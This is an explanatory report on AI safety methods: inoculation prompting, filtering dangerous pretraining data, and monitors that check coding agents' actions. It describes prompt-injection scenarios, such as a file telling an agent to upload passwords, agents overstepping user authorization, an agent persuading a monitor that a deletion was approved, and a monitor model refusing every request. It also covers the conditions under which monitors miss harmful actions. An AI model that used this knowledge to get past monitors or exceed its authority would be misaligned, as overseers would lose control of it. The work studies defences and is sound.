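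### Labeling bad behavior during fine-tuning

Developers face a similar choice in fine-tuning, where a dataset may teach something useful along with something bad. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes how a label can prevent this. The developer fine-tunes the model on the insecure code with a system prompt that describes the assistant as malicious and evil, then leaves that prompt out at deployment. The deployed model very rarely shows the bad behavior, probably because the prompt already accounts for the insecure code, so training does less to change how the model behaves without it.

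The label works only if the model already understands it before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the better a prompt brings out a behavior before training, the better it inoculates against it. The paper's first prompts for bad medical advice often failed to produce it, perhaps because the model refused. The researchers had to try ten rewordings, and the best one asked the model to play a villainous advisor. For some traits, no prompt they used had much effect.

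An inoculated model has still learned the behavior. In *Inoculation Prompting*, telling the insecure-code model that it was evil easily brought the malicious behavior back. System prompts that told it to write insecure code, or even secure code, also did this to some degree. A company that deployed this model as a programming assistant could therefore trigger the behavior by accident with a sensible instruction.

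Blocking prompts that resemble the original label might not prevent this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined which prompts revive two such behaviors in two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. The best predictor was how close a prompt brought the model's hidden state to its state during the labeled training. Similarity in wording or meaning predicted it less well, so prompts that look unrelated to a person can have the same effect on the model. This correlation doesn't prove that the hidden state causes the behavior to return.

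### Text about AI that misbehaves

The web also contains many stories, forum posts and research papers about AI systems that deceive or harm people. A model trained on them might learn that this is how an AI behaves. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic suggested filtering out documents that encourage such behavior and research papers that describe effective strategies for it. This would make a model less inclined to misbehave and leave it knowing less about how to do so effectively.

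Adding text may be a more practical way to shape a model's inclinations than removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained with and without general discussion of AI, and trained some models in each group on extra synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. For models given these documents, filtering out the general discussion brought only marginal gains. The paper concludes that these gains don't justify the complexity of filtering at scale or the risk of deleting useful data.

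If a model forms its idea of an AI assistant from the overall balance of what it reads, a developer can shift that balance by adding good portrayals of AI or by removing bad ones. But a model that has learned how to culture a virus won't forget it, however many harmless documents the developer adds.

### A labeled fact is still a known fact

O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that reconciles the findings on biology and toxicity and fits the evidence. They suggest that toxicity is a general tendency that doesn't require precise knowledge. A model can be rude without having read any particular insult, and it may need to understand rudeness to avoid it. Scientific knowledge, however, is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model without those documents can't easily reconstruct it.

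An imperfect classifier misses some dangerous documents, and the model trains on those as ordinary text whether developers remove or label the ones it catches. With labeling, the model also trains on the caught documents. This hardly matters for abuse, because labeled abuse shows the model what to avoid and only the unlabeled abuse looks like something to imitate. For weapons knowledge, the labeled documents contain the information the developer wanted to keep out.

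Removal works best when few documents contain the fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier misses 1% of dangerous documents at random. If five documents contain a certain procedure, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

If 500 documents contain the procedure, the chance that at least one survives filtering is above 99%. One surviving document won't always be enough for a model to learn the procedure, and a real classifier's misses aren't random. Still, the difference between rare and common material helps explain why filtering suits obscure virology better than programming or bad manners.

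One of the benefits of labels found for toxicity would probably carry over to weapons. A model that starts from a "good" tag would seldom give instructions for a weapon unasked. But chatbots rarely do that anyway, and the danger comes from people who ask on purpose and keep trying. Conditional training leaves the knowledge in the model, so a jailbreak might still extract it, as Chen and colleagues point out. The results on inoculation make this more plausible, because behavior that a model had learned under a label came back under prompts that only loosely resembled the label.

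Easier suppression after training is less useful here. Suppression can work well on a model that its developer hosts, but the Wikipedia experiment suggests that someone could undo it by accident if the model's weights are open.

The best argument for keeping dangerous knowledge in training data is that a model may need it to recognize a dangerous request. A model that has never read about a toxin might help with one step of making it because the step looks like ordinary chemistry. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers some evidence that filtering and refusal training can strengthen each other, so a model apparently doesn't need full knowledge of a subject to learn to refuse questions about it.

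That paper also makes removal more precise by filtering individual tokens, which removes a document's dangerous passages and keeps the rest. The method takes little compute, works even when some labels are wrong, and becomes more effective as models grow. Its classifier still finds text related to a dangerous subject, whether or not that text makes a model more capable of harm, so the filter also removes some harmless knowledge. Chen and colleagues saw this loss mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology, the first subjects affected when they made their filter more aggressive.

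Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would be to train one model on weapons-related text with tags and another without the text, then compare how much each reveals under jailbreaks and after fine-tuning. For now, the case for removing such text rests on separate experiments with different models. The case is strongest for open-weight models, because the user controls the tags. A company that hosts its own model has more reason to consider labels, because it can keep users from setting the tags, check the answers with classifiers and still offer the knowledge to vaccine researchers.

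Developers already discard most of the text they collect, which makes deleting dangerous material less of a sacrifice. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines a widely used pipeline that removes duplicates and low-quality pages and keeps 2.1% of the original tokens. The paper also finds that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to low-quality text, so a developer that loses good documents to a safety filter might be able to replace some of them by relaxing its quality standards.

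Several companies say they filter pretraining data for safety. The documentation for an open-weight OpenAI model, quoted in Fortune (2025), describes filtering out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from its data and plans more specific filters for individual harms. Few companies publish enough to show whether the filtering works. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what several leading developers had disclosed by 2025 and found no precise account of what the developers had removed, how much, or how they had evaluated the result.

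## How much should a monitor see?

An agent can do harm with ordinary skills, such as deleting files or sending email, even if its model lacks dangerous knowledge. Companies therefore use monitors, which are separate models or programs that judge an agent's conduct and can block an action or raise an alarm. Hostile text can mislead a monitor just as it can mislead the agent, but the monitor may lack the context to judge an action if it doesn't read that text.

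Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay a supplier's emailed invoice, and the assistant proposes a payment to an account. A monitor that sees only the request and the proposed payment can confirm that the user asked for a payment, but not whether the account number came from the invoice, came from an injected sentence or was made up by the assistant. If the monitor reads the email to find out, it also reads the attacker's explanation of why the supplier has changed banks.

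Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced for Claude Code in March 2026, shows suspicious text to the agent with a warning but withholds it from the monitor. Auto mode replaces the prompts that ask users to approve risky commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of those prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% rejected a clearly dangerous command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

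### One injected file, two layers

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, and a file in the project contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside server. As Anthropic describes the system, the file passes through it as follows:

1. The agent opens the file. Reading can't change anything, so auto mode allows it without a check.
2. A probe scans the contents before the agent receives them. If it detects the instruction, it adds a warning.
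3. The agent reads the whole file, including the instruction. If it ignores the instruction, the attack has failed.
4. If the agent obeys, it proposes a command that uploads the passwords. A second model, the classifier, then receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software has stripped out everything the tools returned and everything the agent wrote in its own words.
5. The classifier's fast first stage gives a yes or no answer. If it wants to block the command, a second stage judges the same input again, this time with written reasoning.
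6. If the second stage agrees, the command doesn't run, and the agent receives a denial.

The classifier never reads the hostile file, but it doesn't need to, because the user asked for a working test and uploading passwords to a stranger isn't part of that.

The formula for warnings from the first section can be extended to cover both layers. If m is the share of harmful actions that the classifier misses, the attack success rate is

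[(1 − r) × s₀ + r × s₁] × m

With the invented numbers for a strict detector, the part in brackets is 2.9%. If m is 5.7%, about 0.17% of attacks succeed. If the classifier also read the file, the same wording might work on both models. If that raised m to 50%, about 1.5% of attacks would succeed, almost nine times as many. Hiding the file doesn't make the layers fully independent, though, because an attacker can ask for an action that looks ordinary.

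### What the classifier's numbers measure

Anthropic tested the classifier on synthetic data thefts as well as on real actions, for which the first section gave error rates. The dangerous real actions were "overeager" ones, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
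| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The middle row is imprecise. Nine misses out of 52 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

None of these figures measures how many hostile files the probe flags or how often the agent obeys a file that carries a warning.

Trajectory Labs later tested the whole system by running 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the models ran without auto mode, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of the result. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says a researcher reported a successful multi-step attack on auto mode in August 2026, based on only a few trials.

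In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, asking an agent to clean up a pull request doesn't authorize it to overwrite the repository's history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 requests that left the exact target or level of risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorized actions, partly because the classifier never received some of them. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier because users can review and undo them. Among the other 160, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. These requests were much more ambiguous than ordinary ones, so the result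 doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

### Why Anthropic left so much out

Anthropic withholds tool outputs from the classifier mainly to protect it from injections. It withholds the agent's own prose because the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision. For example, the agent could write that the user had already approved a deletion, and the classifier might believe it.

The classifier became worse at judging overeager actions when Anthropic also showed it the agent's prose and the tool outputs. The company suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less room to influence the classifier. When the classifier saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Anthropic didn't publish figures for these variants. It also added the prose and the outputs together, so the comparison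 doesn't show which one made the classifier worse. Still, the test actions were overeager rather than injected, which suggests that extra text can make a monitor less accurate even when nobody is attacking it.

A monitor can also miss problems if it doesn't see a model's prose. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors detected the influence of a hint in the question much less often when they received only a model's final answers than when they also received its reasoning. Those tests contained no hostile text. Anthropic regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary, because a model might hide its intentions in one but reveal them in the other.

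Without tool outputs, the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against injections.

Google made a similar choice for the agent in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a critic that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the model that plans the task, but argues that its job is simpler.

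OpenAI chose differently for Codex, its programming agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to gather missing facts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic injection cases involving malicious code, stolen secrets or uploads. The paper also reports cases in which testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. Anthropic and OpenAI used different test sets, so their published figures don't show which design is better.

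### Does more context help?

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors with different amounts of information about the same actions. The researchers collected 143 unauthorized actions and a sample of 84 authorized ones from runs of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests. Nine models judged these actions using the same procedure. At first, each model received the user's request, the earlier tool calls and the proposed action. The researchers then added tool outputs, followed by the current attributes of each target, such as its owner.

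They repeated the test after adding to each request a sentence that stated its scope. For example, it might limit a cleanup to development files that belong to a particular user and component. The table shows the share of unauthorized actions that the monitors missed.

| What the monitor receives | Original request | Request with its scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
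| The same, plus tool outputs | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus target attributes | 59% | 1% |

With the original requests, more context didn't reduce misses overall, although false alarms fell from 25% to 16%. The effect on misses varied widely between models. Full context lowered the miss rate from 80% to 56% for Claude Sonnet 5 but raised it from 36% to 53% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

This is because 132 of the 143 actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. For example, the name of a file's owner helps a monitor catch a violation only if the monitor has also been given the rule limiting the cleanup to the user's own files.

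A more capable monitor didn't solve this problem either. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But Opus 5.5 refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

The scope sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and few users would write such precise limits. But the sentences helped the agents as well as the monitors. When the three agents repeated the tasks with them, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs. A team can write down some of its limits in advance. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's classifier now reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, and blocks actions that the user has ruled out in conversation.

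This experiment measures the benefit of showing tool outputs to a monitor but not the danger, because all 143 unauthorized actions came from tasks without an attacker. The three agents also ran AgentDojo injection cases, but no agent took an unauthorized action in those cases.

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that judged individual tool calls after reading the agent's history, including any injections. On the AgentDojo records, GPT-4o caught every unsafe call, but its published accuracy implies that it also flagged about 62% of the harmless ones. An attack in the history was apparently enough to make a harmless call look dangerous.

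Training reduced this problem. Mou and colleagues trained their own monitor, TS-Guard, to judge separately whether the user's request was harmful, whether an attack had caused the action and whether the action was safe. It caught 89% of the unsafe calls, and its accuracy implies that it flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. Newer trained monitors still overreact somewhat. *StepGuard* (2026) found that in 79 of its own monitor's 307 false alarms, the agent had handled suspicious content safely.

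### Giving the monitor facts instead of text

A monitor can get some of the missing context without reading whole documents. In Claude Code, software now checks for unsaved work before a command that might destroy it, and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also receives information on whether a destination for code is public or private. An attacker who controls a web page can't easily alter these facts.

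Anthropic added much of this context after Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic added data-handling rules at the same time, so those rules may explain some of the improvement.

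Sometimes the agent can put the missing information into the action itself. If it tries to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the classifier has no record of the variable's value, auto mode blocks the command. The agent can then retry with the full path written out, so the classifier can judge what the command would delete.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives the monitor a record of whether each tool call's arguments came from the user's prompt or from a trusted or untrusted source. In the invoice example, the record would show that the account number came from an email, so the monitor wouldn't have to read the whole email. Like CaMeL's tags, the record can't show whether the number is the one the supplier intended.

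Even a complete command may not reveal what it does. The command `make clean` might delete temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another, depending on instructions stored in the project. Caper, a system that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, developed, finds out by running the command before approving it:

1. Software saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace.
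2. It runs the command with the network disconnected, and records file changes, attempted connections and output.
3. It condenses these records into a report of about 4 kilobytes, roughly 99% smaller than the raw log.
4. A monitor compares the report with the user's task. If it approves, the software keeps the new state. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file, each with a harmless twin that used the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. A version that had to predict the effects also reduced harm but not false alarms.

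Caper can't undo anything that happens outside the workspace, so it disconnects the network. Its monitor reads shortened tool outputs along with the report, so Caper gives the monitor better context but doesn't isolate it from hostile text.

### Why a blocked agent gets a reason

A monitor could stop the whole task whenever it blocks an action, but false alarms would then be very disruptive. At auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4%, a task with 200 harmless checked actions has a

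1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Anthropic therefore returns the denial to the agent, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. A false alarm usually costs one retry. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex, which works in a similar way, found an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials.

Mou and colleagues tested how much the content of the denial matters. They ran an agent on injection attacks from Agent Security Bench and varied what the agent received when TS-Guard judged an action unsafe.

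| What the agent receives | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, because there is no monitor | 86.5% | 52.3% |
| Only a safety rating | 26.0% | 52.5% |
| The rating and the monitor's analysis | 7.0% | 58.1% |

The analysis shows the agent whether an injection seems to have caused the action. An agent given only the verdict that an action is unsafe may keep pursuing the attacker's goal in another way. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that this benchmark exaggerates how often attacks succeed against undefended agents. Even so, the difference between the two kinds of feedback is large.

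Stopping the task when an attack was detected was worse for the user than giving the agent feedback. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent, 1.16% of attacks succeeded with feedback from the monitor, and the agent completed 42.8% of user tasks. With a system that used the same monitor but stopped the task, 0.95% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 20.8% of user tasks. That system also filtered the agent's inputs, which may account for part of the difference.

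A detailed reason for a denial can also help a hijacked agent find a version of the action that the monitor will accept. If the monitor has read hostile text, its explanation might repeat some of it. *StepGuard* therefore doesn't reveal its monitor's reasoning to the agent. In most Claude Code sessions, the denial now names the rule that the action broke, such as the one against data exfiltration, but gives no written explanation.

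Both companies also limit how many blocked attempts an agent can make. In interactive sessions, Claude Code asks the user to take over approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Codex ends its current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews.

### When a subagent may be compromised

Claude Code can delegate part of a task to a subagent, another agent with its own conversation. Inside that conversation, the main agent's instructions look like a user's request, so a monitor there would treat them as authorized. Peters-Gill and colleagues found this weakness when several CaMeL agents worked together. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for.

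A harmless task can go wrong later if the subagent reads an injection. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and final report. If something looks suspicious, the main agent still receives the report, but with a security warning at the top.

Anthropic doesn't explain why it adds a warning instead of discarding the report, but there are good reasons to do so. Discarding the report wouldn't undo what the subagent has already done, and the main agent may need it to find out what went wrong and repair it. If the alarm is false, discarding the report could also waste hours of work. The classifier also checks what the main agent does next, so a harmful action prompted by a misleading report would still have to get past it. That protection doesn't cover actions that auto mode allows without review, or false information that the main agent passes on to the user.
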